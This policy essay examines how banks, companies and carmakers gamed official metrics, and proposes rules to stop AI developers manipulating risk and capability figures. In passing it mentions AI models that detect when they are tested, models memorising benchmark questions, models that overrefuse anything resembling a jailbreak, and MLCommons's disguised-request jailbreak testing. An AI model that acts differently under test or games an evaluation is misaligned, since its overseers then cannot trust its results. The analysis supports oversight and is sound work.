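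| Corporate loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Bank's estimate sets the capital | Fixed weight sets the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks predicted fewer defaults where a low prediction saved them capital, yet more of those borrowers defaulted.

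The two groups of borrowers might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. If a company borrows from two banks, both have to estimate its chance of defaulting within a year. The estimates that set capital were 22–29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, this cut the required capital by 12.5–17.5%. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

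The recession doesn't explain this, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right or slightly too high. Banks also charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about risks missing from the official figure.

All these models had met a version of the use test, which required a bank to show before approval that it had used the model internally for at least three years. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a borrower's estimated risk when its loan moved to the new system. The bias was greater in new lending. Banks underestimated 2009 defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, and 2010 defaults by about 1 point more.

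A model can therefore have a good record until it starts to determine how much capital the bank needs. The use test can show that managers rely on a figure, but they may also rely on other information. A loan officer who has doubts about a company's management can charge the company more interest without entering those doubts in the model.

Large banks gained the most because only they could afford the new system. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the fixed weights.

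Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern without waiting for defaults, by comparing the risk estimates of banks that shared the same large loan. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same borrower. An earlier version, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%.

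The link between low capital and low risk estimates also held within individual banks, whose estimates were lower relative to other banks' when their own capital ratio was lower. This suggests that the link doesn't just reflect banks with little capital being more relaxed about risk. It was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, about which more is known and banks have less room for judgement. The comparison was only between banks, so it can't show whose estimates were right. Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements.

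### Trading losses and a weak penalty

Banks also trade shares, bonds and currencies, and regulators can compare forecasts of trading losses with results every day. A bank reports its value at risk (VaR), typically the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger VaR, but its losses should not exceed that figure more often. Frequent breaches are therefore a sign that the reported VaR is too low.

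Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches, or days when a bank's losses exceeded its own value-at-risk (VaR) estimate, at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, slightly fewer than the 0.63 that an accurate VaR would produce. The average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, so the banks' VaR estimates were too cautious in calm years and far too low in the financial crisis. A regulator who looked only at the average for the whole period would have missed this.

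The crisis surprised almost everybody, so the study compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity (shareholders' capital as a share of assets) was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The effect was stronger after the bank's shares had done badly, which would have made raising new capital expensive, and when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed reliable figures.

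The penalty for understating VaR was mild. A bank had to hold capital of three times its ten-day VaR, and the multiplier rose in steps to four if it had ten or more breaches in a year. Suppose the true ten-day figure is $100 million. A bank that reports it accurately holds $300 million, while one that reports $75 million holds $225 million. If the second bank's daily results follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed its reported VaR on about 4% of days, or ten times a year. Its multiplier will then rise to four, and it will have to hold 4 × 75 = $300 million, the amount it should have held all along. Apart from the extra supervision, the maximum penalty only corrects the understatement, and does so up to a year late. By then the bank may have found it easier to raise capital, or may have been lucky and had few breaches.

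The extra supervision, which begins with a bank's fifth breach in a year, did seem to affect behaviour. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five has less reason because it has already incurred much of the cost. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change abruptly at that point, whereas its incentives do.

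### The output floor

Regulators eventually limited how much a bank could gain from its own models. In 2017 they agreed on an output floor of 72.5%, after disagreements about the level had delayed the final Basel III rules by a year, according to Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed*. The bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, with its own models and with the standard weights, and uses:

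the larger of (model total) and (0.725 × standard total)

If the standard total is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. At a minimum ratio of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. Reducing the model total further, to €50 billion, would not lower this requirement. According to a summary by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, the reforms also constrain some of the estimates used in the models and ban models for some kinds of asset.

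The floor limits the gain from a low estimate but doesn't make the estimate accurate. A bank whose honest total is €90 billion can still understate it by €17.5 billion before the floor applies. A bank already at the floor can swap a safe borrower for a riskier one in the same standard category without needing more capital, which is the old problem with fixed weights. A bank with unusually safe loans must also hold more capital than its risks require.

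Regulators have been slow to adopt the floor. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that it was in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions. According to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*, the EU will not apply it fully until 2032. That is 25 years after German banks began using their own models. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025) notes that the UK planned to introduce the floor in January 2027 with the rest of the package, except for a few rules on trading models that would follow. American regulators were still publishing proposals for their capital rules in March 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

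### Company-defined earnings

Listed American companies must report their earnings under common accounting rules, known as GAAP. Many also publish "adjusted" or "pro forma" earnings, which leave out whatever the company considers unrepresentative. Suppose a company has revenue of $500 million, ordinary costs of $430 million, $40 million of pay in shares, and $25 million of costs from closing an office. Its GAAP profit is $5 million. If it leaves out the last two items, its adjusted profit is $70 million.

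An investor forecasting next year's profit may reasonably ignore the cost of closing an office, since the company won't have to close that office again. Share-based pay is different because employees will expect it again next year. Managers gain from leaving it out if the higher profit figure raises the share price or their bonuses.

A company can also be selective about which unusual items it removes. In 1999 Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts announced quarterly earnings of 63 cents a share, above the 54 cents analysts expected. It disclosed that this figure excluded a one-time charge of $81.4 million, but not that it included a one-time gain of $17.2 million. Without the gain, it would have missed the forecast. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found the announcement misleading, in its first case about pro forma earnings.

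Congress then told the SEC to write rules, which took effect in 2003. Under Regulation G, a company that publishes its own earnings measure must also give the closest GAAP figure and a reconciliation of the two, such as "5 + 40 + 25 = 70" in the example. In earnings releases and formal filings, the GAAP figure must be at least as prominent as the company's own. In filings, a company may not remove a cost as "non-recurring" if it had a similar one in the past two years or is reasonably likely to have another in the next two.

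Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman found in 2003 that companies that excluded more expenses from their own earnings figures had lower cash flows in later years, so the excluded costs were relevant to the future. Investors did not fully allow for this when the earnings came out. In an experiment that Brooke Elliott published in 2006, non-professional investors were swayed by how strongly an announcement emphasised the company's own figure, and reconciling that figure with the official one reduced the effect.

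The company's figure can still be informative. Bradshaw and Sloan showed in 2002 that share prices had come to follow adjusted earnings more closely than GAAP earnings. This could be because adjusted earnings were a better guide to a company's value, or because investors trusted them too much. The other studies suggest that both were true.

Kolev, Marquardt and McVay found that after the SEC intervened, the costs companies excluded from adjusted earnings were, on the whole, more likely to be truly temporary. The companies that stopped publishing adjusted figures tended to be those whose exclusions had been the worst. But costs excluded as "special items" became less likely to be temporary, which suggests that some companies had moved ordinary costs into that category. In terms of the effort model described earlier, the rules made one way of gaming harder, and some companies switched to another.

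A reconciliation shows readers the size of each adjustment but not whether the company classified the costs correctly. In 2023 the technology company DXC paid $8 million to settle SEC charges that it had inflated its adjusted earnings by wrongly classifying ordinary expenses as costs of a merger and related changes. DXC had published a reconciliation, but readers could not have found the error in it. From 2027, international accounting standards will require companies that use them to put the reconciliation for many adjusted earnings measures in the notes to their accounts, where auditors must check it.

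### Laboratory and road emissions

A new car sold in Europe has an official carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions figure, measured in a laboratory test on rollers. The EU uses this figure to check whether each manufacturer meets its target, and many countries base car taxes on it. The alternative is an estimate of the car's emissions on the road, calculated from how much fuel it burns.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the difference since 2001 using records from leasing companies, motoring magazines and drivers who log their fuel online. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the official figure:

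| Laboratory test | Cars from | Road emissions above the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Old European test (NEDC) | 2001 | About 8% |
| Old European test (NEDC) | 2017 | About 39% |
| New test (WLTP), cars in Germany | 2018 | About 8% |
| New test (WLTP), cars in Germany | 2022 | About 14% |

The average official CO2 figure for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 119 in 2017, a drop of 30%. Adding the gap between official and on-road emissions gives about 184 and 165 grams, a drop of 10%, so roughly two thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

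Most of this was legal. The old test was short and gentle, and its rules gave manufacturers a lot of freedom in preparing the car. They could test a version without heavy optional equipment, fit tyres with low rolling resistance and run the test at the warm end of the permitted temperatures. Technology that switches the engine off when the car stops also saved more fuel in the laboratory than on many real journeys, because the test car stood still for almost a quarter of the time. The low test figures made it easier for carmakers to meet their targets and reduced some buyers' tax, but drivers paid for more fuel than the label implied.

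Volkswagen committed fraud, and it involved nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, rather than CO₂. The company installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. American regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 they announced that it had used an illegal "defeat device", which repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In the United States, the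 company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

The EU changed the test and began checking cars outside the laboratory. From September 2017 new models had to take the WLTP, which is longer and faster than the old test and leaves manufacturers less freedom. They also had to pass a road test that measured nitrogen oxides with portable instruments. Regulators initially let diesel cars emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, to allow for measurement error and give manufacturers time to adapt. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

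New cars also carry meters that record how much fuel they use. The Commission published the first results in 2024, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more CO₂ than their official figures, and plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures. The formula for plug-in hybrids assumed that people would charge their cars and drive on the battery much more than they did. The EU has since changed the formula in stages.

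The new test narrowed the gap between official and on-road emissions, but in Germany the gap then nearly doubled in four years. Replacing a gamed metric helps only until manufacturers learn to game the new one, unless someone keeps measuring emissions on the road.

### Which findings apply to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that banks' estimates were furthest off when honest ones would have cost the most. Outsiders therefore have most reason to check an AI developer's figures when a model is close to a threshold and its release depends on the result. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. The researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring ordinary cars in ordinary use. Outsiders can similarly test an AI model in ordinary use if it is on sale, but not if its developer uses it only internally.

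Plosser and Santos's method would be harder to copy because it needs several organisations to assess the same thing independently, and AI developers mostly assess their own models. Its advantage is that it works before anything has gone wrong.

Researchers could measure the errors in banks' and carmakers' figures because the outcomes were common. A bank has about 250 trading days a year, and thousands of companies default. Some AI failures are frequent enough to check in the same way. If a developer estimates that its filters miss one dangerous request in a thousand, a tester can send 10,000 such requests and see whether about ten or a hundred get through.

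Estimates of catastrophic risk can't be checked this way. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The chance of ten years without one is 99% on the developer's estimate and 90% on the true figure, so ten quiet years would be almost no help in telling which is right. It would take about 330 quiet years for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and the model will be obsolete within a few. A developer that warns accurately and then adds good safeguards will also see no catastrophe, so its record will look the same as that of a developer that was wrong but lucky.

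## Rules that limit manipulation of split reporting

Ten years without a catastrophe can't show whether a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk was honest, so rules have to make figures harder to manipulate before anyone knows the outcome. Each rule below blocks a particular kind of manipulation, but each also has drawbacks, and developers can find ways around all of them.

### A reconciliation with every alternative figure

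One rule would require a developer that publishes an alternative estimate to show the official figure beside it and itemize the difference by cause, as American companies must do for adjusted earnings. Anyone who received one figure would then also have the other.

Suppose a developer's official metric is the pace of AI progress compared with the pace without AI's help. The official figure is 1.6, but in a survey the developer's staff say that AI lets them produce 4 times as much. The reconciliation might look like this:

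| Line | Change | Running figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | | 4.0 |
| Some of the extra work adds little to research | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Staff overestimate their own speed-up | −0.3 | 3.5 |
| Research also needs chips, which AI doesn't supply | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| A third of progress comes from larger training runs | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| Unexplained | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| Official figure | | 1.6 |

The developer would have to measure the first two corrections. The next two use Greenblatt's formula from his Redwood Research post: 3.5^0.55 = 2.0, and ⅔ × 2.0 + ⅓ = 1.7. These latter two corrections account for 1.8 of the gap of 2.4, so three quarters of the gap is due to the survey and the official metric measuring different things.

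Each correction needs its own evidence. For the first, reviewers could rate a random sample of the extra work. Kwa (2026) mentions a METR colleague's project in which AI redid the entire statistical method for one sanity check, which is real output but hardly worth the effort it would have taken by hand. He also notes that Anthropic's internal data could resolve at least some of the uncertainty about its code figures. Outsiders can't do this work, which is a good reason to require the developer to do it.

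The second correction is harder to measure. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated AI's help. Estimates from work records are also uncertain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the paper treats them as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

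Because the lines are estimates, a developer can adjust them to get the answer it needs. It could remove the unexplained 0.1 in the example by raising the correction for staff overestimates from 0.3 to 0.6. It could also change the exponent in the formula. Over Greenblatt's plausible range of 0.3 to 0.7, the running figure before the unexplained line varies from 1.3 to 1.9. The developer should therefore choose its methods before it knows the official figure, and readers should be suspicious of reconciliations that never leave anything unexplained.

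The order of the lines also matters. A developer that wanted its survey to look reliable would convert the survey figure into progress first. That conversion lowers the figure from 4 to about 1.8, and the two corrections for error then subtract only 0.1 instead of 0.5.

The rule must also specify how to summarize the answers, for example by median or mean. The 16 Anthropic employees who answered about Claude Opus 4.6 gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean of about 2.5. A commenter on Redwood Research's post compared that mean with the later figure of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that the new model helped 59% more. Using the median would have made the increase 100%.

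### Version numbers, expiry dates and parallel results

An official metric should have a version number, an effective date and an expiry date. The version number and effective date let readers check which test the developer had promised to use. The expiry date forces a review of whether the test still works. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that every major evaluation framework should have an expiry date, because developers and models adapt to any test. The article lists signs that a test is failing, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or improve while real-world results don't.

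A developer could abuse a metric's expiry date by letting the metric lapse just before a release. To prevent this, the old test should stay in force until the board or regulator approves a new one, and the duty attached to the old test should never expire by default.

When the metric changes, the developer should report results under both versions for a stated period, such as its next two risk reports. Suppose the threshold is 50 solved tasks on either version, and a model solves 53 of the 100 old hacking tasks but only 41 of the 100 new ones. A reader who saw only the second result would not know that the model had crossed the threshold on the old test. A reader who saw both could tell that the new test removed the duty triggered by crossing the threshold.

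The rule also has to specify which result counts in the meantime. If the new result counts immediately, the developer still escapes its duty by switching tests. Using the stricter result prevents this until the period ends, but the developer has to run a second round of testing and sometimes keep safeguards for a few months that a better test would have shown to be unnecessary. This burden is greatest when the old test has become so easy that every new model crosses the threshold. A regulator could allow an exception in such cases, provided the developer asks for it before testing its next model.

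Developers can also change their policies more often than they report. Anthropic put four new versions of its policy into effect between 2 April and 8 July 2026, but it must publish a risk report only every three to six months. If developers had to compare each version only with the one before, they could make a large change in small steps, some of which no report would cover. Each report should therefore include the result under the version that applied to the previous report.

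A developer could also say in advance how it expects its tests to change. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for something similar with AI medical devices, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Companies file a plan for what they will modify after a device is in use and how they will check each modification.

### Private questions and a public design

Developers can train a model on any test question they have seen. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a hybrid to prevent this. They would keep a benchmark's content private (the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the formula for the total score). They would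 publish its design, which is what the benchmark claims to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Some organizations already keep test material secret while publishing detailed information about the test. The College Board keeps current questions secret for the SAT, an American university admissions test, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on images that it often keeps secret even after the test, and publishes detailed results. AI tests need more protection than exams for people because testers often have to send the questions through the developer's own service, where the developer can record them. Testers therefore need to replace private questions regularly, which is expensive.

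An official metric can keep its tasks secret, but its threshold and scoring rule have to be public. If a duty applies to models that solve at least 50 tasks, a developer that doesn't know the threshold or how the tasks are scored can't tell what it has promised.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, has put a version of the hybrid into practice. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how MLCommons sent 264 harmful requests to eight openly available models, then sent the same requests disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. MLCommons published the marking rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation and the error rates of its automatic judge. It withheld the specific attacks, the disguised requests, and the judge's decision thresholds and aggregation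 rules. Authorised auditors can ask to see this material, and one member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

MLCommons also withheld each model's results for particular kinds of harm, because it couldn't yet give them a proper margin of error. It had only 24 requests for each kind, and its judge's error rate was above the target. This is a sensible reason, but customers can't see whether a model with a good overall grade did badly on requests about weapons.

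Some people argue that testers should publish the whole test, because any hidden part can conceal bias and favours companies with inside access. They would deal with leaks by continually adding questions. The concern about bias is realistic. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, also sells training data to AI developers, so its clients' models may have practised on similar tasks.

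People have long made similar arguments in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case for openness to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Security researchers now widely agree that relying on secrecy gives false confidence. A flaw exists even if no one has published it, and outsiders who can study a system find flaws that its makers missed.

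This argument supports publishing a test's design much more strongly than publishing its questions. A good cipher still works when everybody knows the method, but Kerckhoffs also expected users to have a secret key that they could change if the enemy got it. Test questions are more like that key, because an exam stops working when everybody has them. Hall and colleagues add that security researchers usually favour telling a system's maker about a flaw first and the public later. Testers could similarly publish questions after retiring them, unless the questions would help an attacker.

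### An outside review when the figures diverge

Another rule would require a developer to convert its alternative estimate into the units of the official metric, using a formula fixed in advance. If the two results fell on opposite sides of the threshold, the developer would have to commission an outside review, so it could not use a reassuring official figure to avoid scrutiny.

In the earlier example, suppose the threshold is 2. The survey result of 4 converts to about 1.8. This and the official 1.6 are both below the threshold, so there is no review. If the next survey gave 6, it would convert to 2.1, and a reviewer would have to find out which figure was wrong. Comparing the unconverted survey result with the official figure wouldn't work, because the two would differ widely every time for harmless reasons.

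This rule's weakness is that the developer decides whether to run the survey. Suppose the survey is worth 3 to the company's managers, the company would lose 8 from a review, and the survey has a 50% chance of triggering one. The expected loss is 4, so the company is better off cancelling the survey. The chance of a review also rises as AI speeds up research, so the company would tend to cancel the survey when outsiders most needed it.

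Greenblatt told Anthropic that it could reasonably leave such surveys out of future system cards if it didn't think they were very informative. That was fair advice when nothing depended on the results, but under this rule it would give developers an easy, respectable excuse for omitting them.

A regulator could prevent this by treating a cancelled survey as a trigger. A developer that cancelled would then lose 8 for certain, while one that continued would lose 4 on average and still gain the benefit of 3. Changing the survey's wording would also have to count as cancelling it, since a developer could otherwise reword the question to make a high answer less likely. Under this rule, companies would hesitate to start measuring anything new. Exempting each new measure for its first year would help.

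Redwood Research suggests that a third party produce the estimate instead, by surveying staff at all the leading companies in the same way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outside organisations design such surveys and use public sources to estimate other figures, such as how many researchers a company employs. Companies would report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence. The paper proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, because no single metric tracks automation reliably. A developer would also find it harder to drop or distort 14 metrics than one.

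### Random audits and the size of the penalty

Suppose a developer reports ten figures and would gain 10 units by manipulating one of them. An auditor checks two figures at random and always recognises manipulation in a figure it checks, so the developer has a 20% chance of getting caught. If the developer keeps its gain when caught, the penalty *F* deters it only if 0.2 × *F* is more than 10, so *F* must exceed 50. If it also loses the gain when caught, its expected gain is only 0.8 × 10 = 8, and a penalty above 40 is enough.

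Auditors often won't recognise manipulation, and the necessary penalty then rises quickly:

| Chance that the auditor recognises manipulation in a figure it checks | Overall chance of getting caught | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | Over 50 | Over 40 |
| 50% | 10% | Over 100 | Over 90 |
| 25% | 5% | Over 200 | Over 190 |
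| 5% | 1% | Over 1,000 | Over 990 |

The auditor has to choose the two figures at random, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could manipulate the other eight. Random checks are also good at catching widespread manipulation. If the developer manipulates five of the ten figures, an auditor who always recognises manipulation has a 78% chance of catching at least one.

AI auditing is probably closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

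Regulators can't always make up for weak detection with larger penalties. For a company with a global turnover of €20 billion, the EU's 3% maximum fine is €600 million. If the company keeps its gain, that fine deters manipulation worth up to €120 million when the chance of detection is 20%, but only up to €30 million when it is 5%, and releasing a major model a week early could be worth more than €30 million.

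Large penalties are also unfair if auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 5% of honest developers, honesty reduces the chance of a penalty from 20% to 5%, and the penalty has to exceed 10 / (0.20 − 0.05), or about 67. If auditors catch only 10% of manipulators, the penalty has to exceed 200. If they catch only 5%, no penalty deters manipulation, because honest developers are just as likely to be penalized.

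Better detection is therefore more useful than harsher punishment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria instead of just checking the company's. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. Under their proposal, an audit's findings would lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer held. These measures require companies to give outsiders access to confidential information, and there are too few qualified auditors to do the work.

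### Separate minimums instead of an average

Several metrics are harder to game than one, but only if the regulator combines them properly. Suppose a regulator scores developers from 0 to 100 on resistance to jailbreaks, protection against theft and how honestly their models behave in tests. One developer scores 50 on each. Raising a score by one point takes 1 unit of resources for jailbreaks, 2 for theft and 5 for honesty.

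| | Jailbreaks | Theft | Honesty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| Cheapest way to average 70 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Cheapest way to score at least 70 on each | 70 | 70 | 70 | 160 |

If the regulator requires the honesty and jailbreak scores to average 70, the developer does nothing about honesty, which is hard to improve. If it can easily raise the jailbreak score by training on the test, it can reach the average with very little real improvement. Different weights would change which score the developer neglects, but it would still work on whichever score raised the average with the least effort. With a separate minimum of 70 for each, even a perfect jailbreak score can't make up for a low honesty score.

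A regulator could instead keep the weights secret. Truong and colleagues describe a 2018 economic model in which an employer announces that it will pick one of two sets of weights at random, so employees have to spread their effort. This can work better than any open scheme in some circumstances, but it's a poor fit for an official metric because the developer couldn't tell beforehand whether it had met its duty.

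Separate minimums are especially useful when a metric is the difference between two scores. MLCommons's main measure, the Resilience Gap, is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers to disguised ones. A model that answers 99% of plain requests and 90% of disguised requests safely has a gap of 9 points. A model that scores 80% and 78% has a gap of 2 points, although it gives far more unsafe answers to both kinds of request.

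Three of the larger models in the benchmark did better under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. They add that a system that does nothing is perfectly safe, so testers should also look at what a model can do. A regulator could set separate minimums for plain requests, disguised requests and useful answers to harmless questions.

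Minimums produce more false alarms, because each extra test is another chance for a good model to fail by bad luck. They also give developers no reason to do better than the minimum, and a developer can still game each test separately.

### What was in force by late 2026

Anthropic had adopted parts of several of these rules in its voluntary policy, but most remained proposals:

| Rule | What existed | What was only a proposal |
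|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Anthropic has to discuss absolute risk even when it justifies a decision by marginal risk | A line for each cause of a gap between two figures |
| Versions | Anthropic dates and numbers its policy and publishes a log of changes | Expiry dates, and results under the old and new versions together |
| Hybrid tests | MLCommons and NIST run them, but neither regulates AI | A hybrid test as the official metric for a legal duty |
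| Gap-triggered review | Anthropic's board and trust have to approve some risk reports that rely on marginal risk | An outside review when an official figure and an alternative diverge |
| Random audits | Anthropic has promised a roughly yearly outside review of its procedures, and the European Commission can evaluate models | Random checks of published figures |
| Separate minimums | Anthropic assesses each main threat against its own threshold | Minimum scores on several tests of the same risk |

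The approval rule in Anthropic's policy comes closest to a gap-triggered review. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its models add little to a high level of risk across the industry, the board and the trust must also approve it. But no outsider has to review the report, and Anthropic itself judges whether the industry's risk is high.

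California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can still mislead two audiences by giving each a different true figure. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures wouldn't detect this either, because it covers whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, such as publishing risk reports on time, and not whether the conclusions in those reports were right.
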